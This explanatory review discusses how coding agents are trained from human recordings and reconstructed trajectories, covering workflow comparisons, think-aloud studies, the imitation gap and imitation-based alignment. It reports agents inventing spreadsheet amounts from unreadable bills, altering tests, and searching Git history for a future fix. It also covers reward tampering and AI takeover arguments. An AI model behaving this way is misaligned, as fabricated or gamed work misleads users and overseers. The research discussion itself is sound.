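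Wang, Shao and colleagues compared such different records by turning each one into a workflow, a sequence of steps with a goal for each. A program first splits the session wherever the screen changes sharply. A language model then joins neighbouring pieces that serve the same purpose, describes the goal in words, and groups small steps into larger ones. So the goals are inferred, as they are in reconstructed trajectories, but from much fuller evidence. A language model judged that the goal fitted the actions in 92.8% of human steps and 95.6% of agent steps, and people who checked its judgements largely agreed.

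These descriptions can still be wrong. When one agent couldn't read scanned bills, it invented plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet. In such cases the inferred goal often repeated the task's instructions, such as extracting data from receipts, even though the agent had extracted nothing. A step with that label could match that of a person who had read the bills.

In the recordings, the freelancers often reread the instructions during long tasks, which the agents did not do. They also often checked intermediate results, for example by opening an image file to see whether it was valid, and some agents checked their output too. Wang, Shao and colleagues suggest that people reread instructions because they forget details or want to resolve an ambiguity before the next step. The screenshots look the same in both cases. The reason matters for training because an agent with the full instructions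 in its context has less need of a reminder but may still have an ambiguity to resolve.

Recordings probably understate how much people check their work. Someone who edits a slide by hand sees each change immediately, so checking it takes no separate action and doesn't appear as a step. The check does appear when someone creates the slide with a program, because they have to open the file afterwards to see the result.

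### How similarity depends on the level of detail

The researchers measured the similarity of two workflows as the share of their combined steps that had a match in the other workflow. A language model proposed the matches and the researchers corrected them. In the table, "independent" means that the person worked without AI tools.

| Workflows compared | Level of detail | Matching steps |
|---|---|---|
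| Independent people with one another | Main steps | 84.0% |
| People with agents | Main steps | 83.0% |
| Agents with people's steps that used programs | Finer steps | 34.9% |
| Agents with people's other steps | Finer steps | 7.1% |

The agents resembled people in their main steps almost as closely as people working independently resembled one another, and 99.8% of the matching steps came in the same order. Most of the similarity disappeared at the next level of detail. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including logos and slides, while people mostly worked in visual tools such as PowerPoint.

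A hypothetical version of the Waitress fix shows how both results can be true. A person and an agent might each find the code that trims the header, change it and run the tests. To find the code, the person opens several files and scrolls through them, while the agent runs one search command. Whether the agent worked like a person depends on whether "find the code" counts as one step or several.

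The tasks may also partly explain the 83.0%. If the instructions ask for clean data, then an analysis, then slides, hardly anyone will make the slides first. The two lower figures are hard to judge without knowing how well two people match when they choose different tools. An Excel user and a Python user might also have little in common at that level.

The agents are also old. They were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands that ran on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, models from 2024 and early 2025. Their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, but that gap is weak evidence about agents at the end of 2026. Newer agents may use visual tools more readily, or may rely on programs even more, and someone would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

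Wang, Shao and colleagues also gave a person's workflow to an agent as guidance. With the workflow, an agent that had failed to extract data from the bills went through them one by one, as the person had, and succeeded. But a workflow did not help an agent that couldn't find the right files, probably because it already had a plan and couldn't carry it out. These are only two demonstrations, but they suggest that a record of the main steps is useful when an agent lacks a plan.

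### Meta's recordings of its staff

The freelancers agreed to record one task for pay. Meta tried to collect similar data from its own workforce. In April 2026, it told staff that it was installing software on US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The data would help train agents to perform work tasks by themselves. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* that the software also took some screenshots.

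When Meta announced the programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, it argued that AI models were good at research and coding but still lacked basic computer skills, such as choosing from drop-down menus and using keyboard shortcuts. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. The stated aim was therefore to teach models to operate software. Keystrokes and clicks are suitable evidence for that, but teaching models why an employee chose one action over another would require more.

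Employees had no way to opt out at first, and more than 1,800 eventually signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that they were helping to train their replacements. By May, Meta had begun notifying about 8,000 employees, roughly a tenth of its workforce, that they would lose their jobs (Quartz, 2026).

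The recordings also affected people who did not have the software, because messages from staff outside the United States could appear on the screens of American colleagues. HR Grapevine (2026) noted that this raised questions under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, although Meta said it had informed the staff concerned.

In early June, Meta let employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes and allowed some to request exemptions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). Opponents still demanded that the company end the programme. Then an engineer found that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. Meta paused the whole programme, as Washenko (2026) reported on 22 June in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*.

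In mid-September, Business Standard, citing Business Insider, reported that the programme was still suspended. Meta had not cancelled it, but indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. The company had not said how it had used the data or whether it had trained any models on it.

Voluntary participation would address the strongest objection, but it would also change the data. Volunteers may work differently from people who refuse, and those who pause the tracking for sensitive tasks leave those tasks out of the recordings. Privacy concerns made it hard to recruit experienced programmers for CodingTracker, even though it recorded much less.

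### When people can report their thoughts

Even a complete screen recording leaves out the guess that sent the Waitress developer to the wrong file. Psychologists have long tried to capture such thoughts by asking people to think aloud. *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, a study of programmers, instructs participants to say everything that passes through their minds, including confusion and hypotheses. After 20 seconds of silence, the experimenter asks what they are thinking.

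*Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), by the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, gives the standard account of when people's reports of their own thinking are reliable. They argued that people can report what they are attending to at the moment. If the thought is already in words, saying it aloud takes little effort. Putting an image into words takes longer, but need not change which thoughts follow. But to explain or justify a step, people have to come up with reasons that the task itself did not require. Reports made afterwards depend on memory and are less reliable the longer people wait.

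The account also predicts that people will usually not mention steps they have practised until they need no attention. A developer who has fixed many similar bugs might open task.py at once and be unable to report any reasoning that led there.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) contains the best-known evidence against trusting people's explanations of their own behaviour. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a general theory of what would cause it, much as an observer would.

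If someone asks the Waitress developer a week later why the line had to be removed, the developer may cite the web standard because it is a good reason, whether or not they thought of it at the time. A language model does something similar when it writes a rationale for a commit.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The shoppers were explaining why they had made a choice, whereas Ericsson and Simon defended reports of what people are thinking as they work. A developer can probably report "I'll check the parser next" accurately but may be wrong about why the parser came to mind. Transcripts of people thinking aloud are therefore better evidence of which ideas they considered, and in what order, than of what caused those ideas.

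The wording of the instructions matters too. Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies in 2011 and found no sign that plain thinking aloud changed how accurately people performed. When experimenters asked for explanations, performance improved. A company that asked its developers to justify every step would get more informative transcripts, but the developers would be working more carefully than usual.

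### Thinking aloud at scale

Most classic studies had only a few participants because researchers had to analyse each transcript by hand. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the analysis and recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, a player could answer 2 × (3 + 4 + 5). Like a commit, the finished equation leaves out the combinations the player tried first.

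Each player had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. Software prompted players to speak more if they had been too quiet for 20 seconds. A speech recognition program transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the player's search. In the graph, a player who says "three plus four" moves from the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 2, 5 and 7.

Despite the prompts, 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts contained nothing relevant to the task. After other exclusions, 4,947 usable attempts from 541 people remained. The game lasts only minutes and is easy to talk about, so the losses could be larger in a long day of programming.

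Another 60 people played without instructions to speak. They solved 53% of their problems, compared with 49% for people who thought aloud on the same problems. This difference could be due to chance. Speaking slowed people down, from an average of 118 seconds to 125. The same problems were hard for both groups, so Wurgaft and colleagues found no evidence that talking changed how people approached them.

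Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded the whole collection in under two hours for $74. This would have taken 816 hours at the pace of the two researchers who coded a sample by hand. The model's graphs agreed with the researchers' graphs less well than the researchers agreed with each other, though for many attempts the difference was small.

The graphs contain information that the answers alone don't. People succeeded in only 20% of attempts at problems that require division, compared with 59% for the others. Of those who failed the division problems, 47% never tried dividing. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that many people didn't consider it. That is likely, although some may have considered it without saying so. But the graphs can't represent remarks such as "There has to be some multiplication here", which express a plan without specifying the exact operation.

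These recordings would suit a test that compares thoughts inferred from the finished equation with the transcript, which is an independent record. Programming would be harder to test, because developers don't choose from a fixed set of moves.

### Comparing spoken and generated reasoning

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared people's spoken reasoning with text from models. The study collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud about 30 problems that needed no expert knowledge, and 450 written traces from 15 models on the same problems. GPT-4.1 scored each trace for 28 elements of reasoning, such as setting goals, checking a step or working backwards. The scores run from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), with an adjustment for length.

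One problem describes a close friend who takes a day or two to answer messages. A participant and a small model, Olmo-3-7B, both concluded that the friends had different styles of communication. The participant used 285 words and talked about why the delay hurt, while the model used 744 and worked through possible diagnoses like an outside observer.

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 were more frequent there. People scored higher on only two, awareness of the situation and awareness of their own knowledge and abilities. Li, Kargupta and colleagues point out that people leave practised steps unsaid, so part of the difference may come from the method.

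Accuracy is another possible explanation. The average score for a group is a mixture of its correct and incorrect traces. If *q* is the share of correct ones, people's scores for logical coherence give

$$1.32 = 1.81\,q + 1.02\,(1-q), \qquad q \approx 0.38$$

The same calculation gives about 80% for the models, so the study compares people who were mostly wrong with models that were mostly right. Looking only at correct traces reverses one of the two human advantages. People scored higher than models for self-awareness across all traces (0.86 to 0.80), but lower in correct traces (0.82 to 0.87). People still lead in awareness of the situation, 0.55 to 0.49.

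Judgments of correctness also need some caution because, for problems with no single right answer, GPT-4.1 judged responses against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. People may have lost marks for answering in ways a language model would not.

The finding about coherence is more robust because it compares people's correct traces with people's incorrect ones. Logical coherence was 77% higher in the correct traces, while models' traces were almost equally coherent whether right or wrong. When people go wrong, they often contradict themselves or say that they are bad at this sort of problem. A language model that writes a failed attempt for a reconstructed trajectory may make it sound much more orderly than a real one.

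### Recordings that mix human and AI work

In the comparison by Wang, Shao and colleagues, 24.5% of the human workflows, or about twelve sessions, involved AI tools. Most of those people used AI for single steps, and their workflows still had a 76.8% match with those of people working independently. When people handed over the whole task, the match fell to 40.3% because they spent their time reviewing and debugging the results. Only about three sessions were of this kind, so the exact figure isn't reliable, but the shift to reviewing and debugging is easy to believe.

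In programming, such sessions are now easy to find. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,579 conversations between 899 developers and the AI assistants in their editors. The developers had used a tool that saves the conversations in the project folder, and had published them with their code without any request from researchers.

These records contain people's goals in their own words, which keystrokes lack. The developers usually refined a request over several messages instead of specifying it in full at the start. They asked the assistant for planning documents and set limits on what it could change. But they also delegated much of the thinking. They often pasted in an error message without diagnosing it, asked how the program worked instead of reading the code, and had the assistant check the result. A model could learn much more from these sessions about how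 people direct an assistant than about how they find a bug.

The projects were mostly small. Two-thirds had a single contributor, and the median project had 15 commits over four active days, so established teams may work differently. Tang, Xu and colleagues also left out 1,705 sessions with command-line agents, partly because those logs mix the user's messages with tool output and system messages, which makes the user's contribution hard to isolate.

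Commits present the same problem with fewer clues. Bock and colleagues describe authorship as a spectrum from human to AI, and say current tools can't tell where on it a commit falls. They also point out that an agent can produce a series of commits with realistic times, messages and changes. A detailed, step-by-step history is therefore no longer good evidence that a person did the work. If a pipeline treats an agent's history as human work, a model trained on it learns partly from an earlier model. Bock and colleagues want toolmakers to label automated and manual activity, which would help with future data but not with commits already in repositories.

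Researchers who want recordings of people working without AI can use older ones such as CodingTracker's, but the tools are old and the sample is small. They can also ask people to work without AI, though many developers no longer normally work that way. Selecting people who appear not to use AI is less reliable. The 400 "non-users" in the study by Sergeyuk and colleagues had never opened the JetBrains assistant, but they could have asked ChatGPT in a browser and pasted its answer into the editor.

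## Learning from demonstrations written with the answer in hand

A language model that writes a reconstructed trajectory usually has the finished change in its prompt, whereas a developer in a recorded session doesn't yet know how the work will end. The prompt therefore supplies hindsight information that a model trained on the trajectory won't have on a new task. Reconstructed trajectories also tend to leave out mistakes, so they contain few examples of how to recover from one. Either problem can make imitation fail, even if every line of code in the training data is real.

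### Averaging over what the learner cannot see

Let *s* be the full situation, including everything the demonstrator knows, and let *o* be the part that the learner can see. The demonstrator takes action *a* with probability π_demo(*a* | *s*). The learner needs a single set of probabilities, π(*a* | *o*), for all the situations that look the same to it. Behaviour cloning penalises it by −log π(*a* | *o*) for each action in the data, so its average penalty when it sees *o* is

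$$-\sum_a \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{demo}}(a \mid s) \,\big|\, o\big]\,\log \pi(a \mid o)$$

A sum of this form is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal, which gives

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{demo}}(a \mid s) \,\big|\, o\big]$$

The learner therefore does best under this penalty by averaging the demonstrator's behaviour over everything it can't see. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* for learners that can represent any rule based on *o*. They use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the demonstrator's behaviour and the learner's.

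Suppose a bug lies in one of four files, each equally likely, and the bug report contains no clue about which. Running a test would produce an error message that names the file. A pipeline that has the finished change writes trajectories that open the right file at once. The probability that the trained model opens file 3 is then

$$\pi(\text{open file 3} \mid \text{report}) = \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 0 = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

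The same holds for the other files, so the model guesses and is right 25% of the time. It never runs the test, because none of the demonstrations include that step. A million more trajectories of this kind would not help, since the model has already learned what they contain. If a tenth of them began with running the test, the model would run it first a tenth of the time, and it would open the right file first in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5% of cases.

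Real bug reports usually contain some clues. The Waitress report was about header values, and a model could learn something useful from many such reports about which files tend to be at fault. The imitation gap covers only the part of the demonstrator's choice that the visible text can't explain. When *daVinci-Dev* puts the right file straight after the report, its examples probably teach a mixture of sound associations and guesses.

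Guessing can also be much worse than a cautious method that the demonstrator had no reason to use. Weihs and colleagues describe a game with several doors. In a version with four, the first door is worth 1 point but opens only with an unknown code, which an agent could learn by trial and error. Of the other three doors, one earns 2 points and the other two lose 2 points each. A demonstrator who knows which door earns 2 points always opens it. The imitator, which doesn't know this, picks among the three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average, although learning the code would have earned it a point every time.

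In a grid version of another task, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the learner could see. Learners did better when the teacher's view was closest to their own. This supports recording developers who don't know the answer yet. But recordings can have an imitation gap too. A Waitress developer who remembered that task.py trims text would open that file immediately, and the log would not include the memory.

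### Guesses that the model treats as evidence

A wrong guess can also mislead the model about what to do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's games, but not given the prize's location, picks a box at random. The opened box always contained the prize in its training data, so the model then predicts with certainty that the box it picked contains the prize.

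In the four-file example, a model that has just opened file 3 at random would infer that the bug is there, because every file opened in training was the faulty one. The probability is still 25%. The model may then explain and "repair" code that was fine. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, which means that choosing a file without information about the bug's location provides no evidence that the bug is there. The model should learn only from the effects of the choice, such as the contents of the file or the result of a test.

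Some details that a generator copies from the finished code don't cause this problem. Ortega and colleagues point out that it is correct to treat an action as evidence about a hidden fact if the action comes first and determines that fact. For example, when a programmer starting a new project decides to call a function `add`, that decision makes `add` the right name. Hindsight about such free choices does little harm, so the trajectories of Zeng and colleagues, in which imagined programmers build projects from nothing, should suffer less than reconstructed bug fixes. Hindsight can still affect these trajectories because some details of a project depend on things outside it, such as the format of a file that another program produces.

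The delusion also weakens when the model's input contains enough to identify the task. A detailed error message in the bug report would give the model nearly the same information the demonstrator had. The risk is therefore greatest for vague reports, which also need the most investigation.

### Effects that the model mistakes for causes

Hindsight harms a learner that sees too little, but extra information can also mislead a learner. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a model that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. When the model drives, the light stays off because the model hasn't braked, so it doesn't brake for pedestrians.

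They cite another group's driving experiment that showed the same symptom. A model that could see the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one that couldn't (perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989), but it drove worse, with about 6.5 collisions in the test drives against 3.4. A model that better predicts held-out demonstrations may therefore still do the task worse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common form of the error, in which an imitator that sees the past learns to repeat its previous action.

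Pipelines can create such misleading signals themselves. *daVinci-Dev* lists a file as "found" because the developer later changed it. The training text puts this list before the edits, so a model could learn to edit every file it has opened. A person often opens a file, sees that it's irrelevant and leaves it alone. Nobody has measured how much of this confusion remains in large coding models, which also train on plenty of other material. De Haan and colleagues tested much smaller models on games and simple control tasks.

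### How small errors grow

Even without hindsight, a cloned model's mistakes can compound. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the quadratic growth in loss mentioned earlier. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step and, in the worst case, never recovers. The probability that it has gone wrong by step *t* is at most ε*t*, so the expected number of bad steps in a task of *T* steps is at most

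$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon t = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, a learner would take an average of about 2 bad steps in a 20-step task and about 7 in a 40-step task. If it recovered immediately after each error, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner attempts the task, and an expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the training data, retrains the learner, and repeats. The learner thus gets demonstrations for the situations that its own mistakes produce. If the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Software tasks often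 meet this condition, because a programmer can undo a bad edit.

DAgger needs an expert, and the developer behind an old commit isn't available. A language model with the finished change could stand in, but its corrections would be based on hindsight. In the four-file example, suppose the learner opens file 1 and finds nothing. The model would correct it by naming the file that contains the bug. Averaged over many tasks, these corrections teach the learner to try one of the other three files at random. It would then find the bug after opening 2.5 files on average, but it still wouldn't run the test. Corrections can therefore teach the learner to recover from a wrong guess without closing the imitation gap.

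The quadratic growth is a worst case, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain cloning can avoid it. The older analysis counted errors step by step. Foster, Block and Misra instead consider how likely the learner is to depart from the demonstrator anywhere in a whole trajectory. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected loss is at most proportional to

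$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

where *R* is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could adopt, and *n* is the number of demonstrations. If the only reward is one point for passing the tests at the end, *R* is 1 however long the task is. If every step earns up to a point, the loss grows in proportion to length, but not to its square.

The result requires the logarithmic penalty, which language models already use. Applying the same parameters at every step, as a language model does, also helps, because otherwise log |Π| would grow with the length of the task. In the researchers' tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse. But when demonstrators' choices vary, as developers' surely do, and every step counts, the number of demonstrations needed can in the worst case again grow with the square of the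 length.

The guarantee that protects plain cloning from compounding errors depends above all on the learner being able to represent the demonstrator's behaviour. A demonstrator with hindsight violates this condition, because the choice of file depends on something the learner can't see. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when the condition fails, and mention information that only the demonstrator has as one possible reason. They prove that errors then grow with length again, and that no method which simply adds up a penalty for each token can fully prevent this. Hindsight therefore removes the guarantee as well as causing bad guesses.

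### Training with mistakes left in

If leaving out recovery from mistakes is a real problem, models should benefit from examples that include mistakes and corrections. The clearest experiment is in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, where Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and an algorithm makes the responses that earned a reward more likely. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same training Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

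Gandhi and colleagues noticed that Qwen often checked its results and abandoned approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did. To test whether this mattered, they fine-tuned Llama on solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that contained such behaviour, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. When the fine-tuning used meaningless placeholder text of the same length instead, Llama scored about 30% to 35%, so extra length doesn't explain the gain. Solutions that showed the right behaviour but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

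The researchers then tried ordinary mathematical web pages, where checking and backtracking were rare. They selected pages that contained such behaviour and had another model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. After training on 8.3 million tokens of this text, Llama again improved about as much as Qwen. A control set of the same size and format, made from pages with little such behaviour, helped much less. This is good evidence that finished, tidy text can lack something a learner needs. However, the benefit appeared after reinforcement learning, and the test was a puzzle with few possible moves. Gandhi and colleagues leave open which behaviours matter for coding.

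In *FC-SWE* (2026), a software agent that fails to fix an issue during reinforcement learning gets a second attempt with information from the first in its context. In the comparison run, the second attempt started from the original issue, without the failed change, the test feedback or the earlier steps.

| | Failed attempt in context | Issue only |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first attempt | 41.7% | 40.4% |
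| Solved within two attempts | 52.8% | 47.9% |
| First failures solved at the second attempt | 19.0% | 12.6% |

The first attempts hardly differed, but the agent that could see its failures during training was 50% more likely to recover from a failure. Having a second try during training wasn't enough to teach this. But the agent learned from its own errors and from a reward instead of a demonstration, so the result doesn't show that copying other people's errors would work equally well.

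Other results support training on cleaner data. In *SWE-Mirror*, Wang, Zan and colleagues (2025) had Claude models attempt 15,000 tasks three times each and kept 6,431 successful trajectories. Training on these and 6,025 others from earlier work raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-Bench Verified by 46 points. Examples from the P2T method, which selects for short continuations, also produced a slightly better model than the same number of ordinary successful rollouts.

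In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) cleaned their data by correcting malformed commands, removing a planning tool that the agent used badly, and discarding about 500 successful but low-quality trajectories, such as those in which the agent had altered the tests. Discarding these trajectories raised the score from 40.4% to 41.0%. Adding about 4,000 failed trajectories, in which the agent had found the right file but failed to repair it, raised the score by another 1.2 points. Both gains are small, since a point on this benchmark is only five issues.

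These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a successful trajectory can contain many errors. Selecting by outcome removes only the attempts that never recovered from their errors. Like *Nanbeige 4.2-3B*, Tao and colleagues leave failed steps in the text without training the model to imitate them. In the Waitress story, a model trained this way would have the wrong edit and the failed test in its context, but would learn to predict only the undo and the search that followed. Masking the failed steps and ordering the tasks from easy to hard together added 3.8 points.

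Masking needs care in programming, because a failed test can be what the programmer wanted. Tao and colleagues mask steps associated with failing tests as well as those with broken commands. In the four-file example, the most useful action is to run a test whose failure identifies the file. Masking every step associated with a failing test would stop the model from learning to do this.

### Hiding the answer from the generator

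The most direct remedy for hindsight is to let the demonstrator see only what the learner will see. Its choices then can't depend on the answer, and the imitation gap disappears. But the demonstrator may not find the answer, so hard tasks drop out of the data, and the solutions that remain may differ from what the developer did. The learner then imitates an agent's way of working, and the developer's change is used at most to check the result.

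*SWE-Bench++* (2025) describes a compromise for tasks on which leading models had always failed. The pipeline extracts the important functions and their dependencies from the real change and gives them to the agent as hints, which raises its success rate from 0% to about 70%. But the resulting demonstrations still depend on hindsight. Including the hints in the training text means the learner practises an easier task than it will face later, while omitting them leaves it to imitate choices whose reasons are missing from the text.

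A generator that has the answer can still use it after being told to write as if it didn't. It may avoid mentioning anything the imagined programmer hasn't seen, yet open the right one of four files every time. A researcher could detect this by counting how often the first file opened is one that the finished change modifies, and comparing that rate with the rate for an agent that never saw the change. In the four-file example, the rates would be 100% and 25%. P2T goes further than an instruction by checking the rewritten steps, and the drop in score without these checks suggests that unjustified steps do harm.

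Weihs and colleagues offer an alternative that leaves the demonstrations unchanged. Their method, ADVISOR, trains an extra model to predict the teacher's action from what the learner can observe. The learner imitates the teacher where this model succeeds and relies on reinforcement learning where it fails, because failure means the teacher is probably using hidden information. On navigation and other simulated tasks, ADVISOR did better than imitation or reinforcement learning alone and better than the usual combinations of the two. Nobody appears to have tried it on reconstructed programming sessions.

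### Inserting dead ends

A generator could also add wrong turns to a reconstructed trajectory. The imagined programmer might open file 1, find nothing wrong, and then open file 3. This gives the learner examples of recovering from a wrong turn, and the contents of the files can be real. Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest that backtracking written by a language model can help prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

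Even when the generator includes wrong turns, it chooses them using the answer. If it always inserts exactly one dead end before the file with the bug, the first file opened in training never contains the bug. A model trained on these demonstrations might then move on from the first file even when the bug is there. It would also have no example of what to do after two wrong files. To avoid such patterns, the generator would have to do the task itself, choosing files without using the answer and stopping only when the contents or a test revealed the bug.

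To imitate people, the demonstrations must also include dead ends where people make mistakes, as the experiment with student programs suggested. If a language model chose the errors, they would reflect its predictions of how developers go wrong.

### Rollouts and the effect of keeping only successes

Rollouts in a working environment restore real observations, including error messages, and the agent's real responses to them. But agents sometimes find the answer in places where a developer couldn't have looked. Tao and colleagues found their agent searching the project's Git history for the future commit that fixed the bug. They now delete all commits made after the issue's date, and for artificially inserted bugs they delete the whole history. In a trial on 100 tasks, this lowered the share of valid trajectories only from 31% to 30%, so the agent rarely relied on these commits. Any trajectory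 that did would still have taught the learner to look up an answer that isn't available in new tasks.

Selecting successful rollouts can bring hindsight back even if the agent never saw the answer. Suppose an agent facing the four files guesses half the time and runs the test half the time, and that it succeeds only if the first file it opens is the right one. All the runs with a test succeed, but only a quarter of the guesses do. Among the successful runs, the share that ran the test is

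$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25} = 80\%$$

The selection therefore favours the better method, which is why it works well in practice. But the remaining 20% are lucky guesses, and each looks as if the agent knew where the bug was. If the agent had always guessed, every retained run would go straight to the right file, like a trajectory written with hindsight. Keeping failed runs, as *daVinci-Dev* does for mid-training, avoids this distortion but also trains the model on attempts that didn't work. *daVinci-Dev* did not test the failed runs separately from the successful ones.

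### Reinforcement learning afterwards

In reinforcement learning, the model acts using only the information it has and is rewarded for the result. In the four-file example, a model that sometimes ran the test would succeed more often on those attempts, so training would make it run the test more often. Reinforcement learning can therefore repair the damage done by demonstrations written with hindsight, and Weihs and colleagues think this is why it so often improves models that began by imitating.

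Reinforcement learning works only if the model tries the better action often enough to earn a reward for it. In the game with the doors, imitation teaches the agent never to touch the door with the code. The agent then has to unlearn that habit through reinforcement learning and enter a long code by chance, so it would have been better off without any imitation. A coding model will probably start from a better position, because it will have seen people run tests elsewhere in its training data. But Llama's poor progress on Countdown before it learned to backtrack suggests that the starting behaviour can matter a lot.

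The reward also changes what the model learns. In one of Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, Llama had learned four strategies that people use. Reinforcement learning then strengthened two of them, checking and backtracking, but weakened the other two, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen gradually stopped putting its checks into words and tried one solution after another. These changes suited the puzzle but did not make either model's reasoning more like a person's, and a reward for correct answers does nothing to preserve that likeness.

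## What imitation-based alignment needs from its demonstrations

Some safety researchers care whether a model reasons as a person would because they hope agents will be safer if they work as people do, though a company that wants working code may not care. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend, and imitation-based alignment is the proposal to do this by having agents copy how people act or reason. Versions of this proposal differ in what agents would copy, so they need different things from the data.

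### Why copying people might be safe

The simplest version of imitation-based alignment is a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in its situation and does that. Arbital's *Against mimicry* argues that the idea is more sensible than it first appears, but still seriously flawed. The essay defines "in its situation" by imagining that the user operates the AI by remote control and produces outputs in the same format as the AI. By that standard, the best demonstrations for a coding agent would come from people who issue the same commands as the agent and read the same replies. A developer clicking through an editor is in a somewhat different situation.

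Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a bolder argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and then allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, whereas an advanced imitator should be a good one. Cohen and Hutter see much more danger in reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods, because those agents are trained for competence rather than likeness to people. The argument covers only extinction, so it doesn't rule out lesser harms that people occasionally cause, such as deleting a customer's database.

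But nobody has ever had the chance to take total control, so we can't tell from history what people would do with it. Some would surely abuse it. A better reason to expect an imitator to be safe is that copying people probably wouldn't give it that much power.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite view. In one of these, David Krueger argues that "do this optimally" can be a simpler rule than "do this as a person would", so a model might learn the wrong rule and apply it in new situations. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to explain all its training data, and that even very careful human work is easy to distinguish from optimal planning. They also doubt that anyone could assemble a dataset of purely optimal actions, because people can't recognise them.

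Reconstructed trajectories come closer to such a dataset than recordings do, because the imagined developer opens the right file at once and never undoes an edit. This is still far from seizing power, so it doesn't overturn the conclusion about extinction. But the reply to Krueger relies on the data looking human, and it looks less human without the detours.

Wyeth, in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, argues that any aligned AI would have to understand a person's values in detail and also care about them, and that getting it to care is surprisingly hard. A faithful model of the person avoids that problem, because running the model means pursuing those values as the person would. But the model has to stay faithful in unfamiliar situations and over long periods, which Wyeth describes as really hard. The safety case therefore depends on the demonstrations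 and on how the model generalises from them.

### Judging the steps instead of the result

Process supervision means training an AI system by judging whether each step is sensible, without waiting to see how the whole task turns out. Suppose an AI system reviews the evidence on whether iron supplements would help someone. Its supervisors may never learn the true answer, but they can check whether it found the relevant trials and read them correctly.

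The safety claim is that if training rewards good-looking results, a capable enough system will eventually learn to tamper with the measurements because that is easier than doing the work. Judging each step on its merits removes the reward for tampering. This requires people to divide a long task into short steps that make sense separately, and to demonstrate or judge each one without relying on the outcome.

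Reconstruction often breaks that last condition. Zeng and colleagues' search keeps a thought if it makes the finished file easier to predict, so it selects steps by their result. This is closer to outcome supervision, even though the output looks like process data. P2T is closer to the proposal because it checks whether a rewritten step follows from what the agent has seen so far, but it also discards the whole trajectory if the final code fails the tests.

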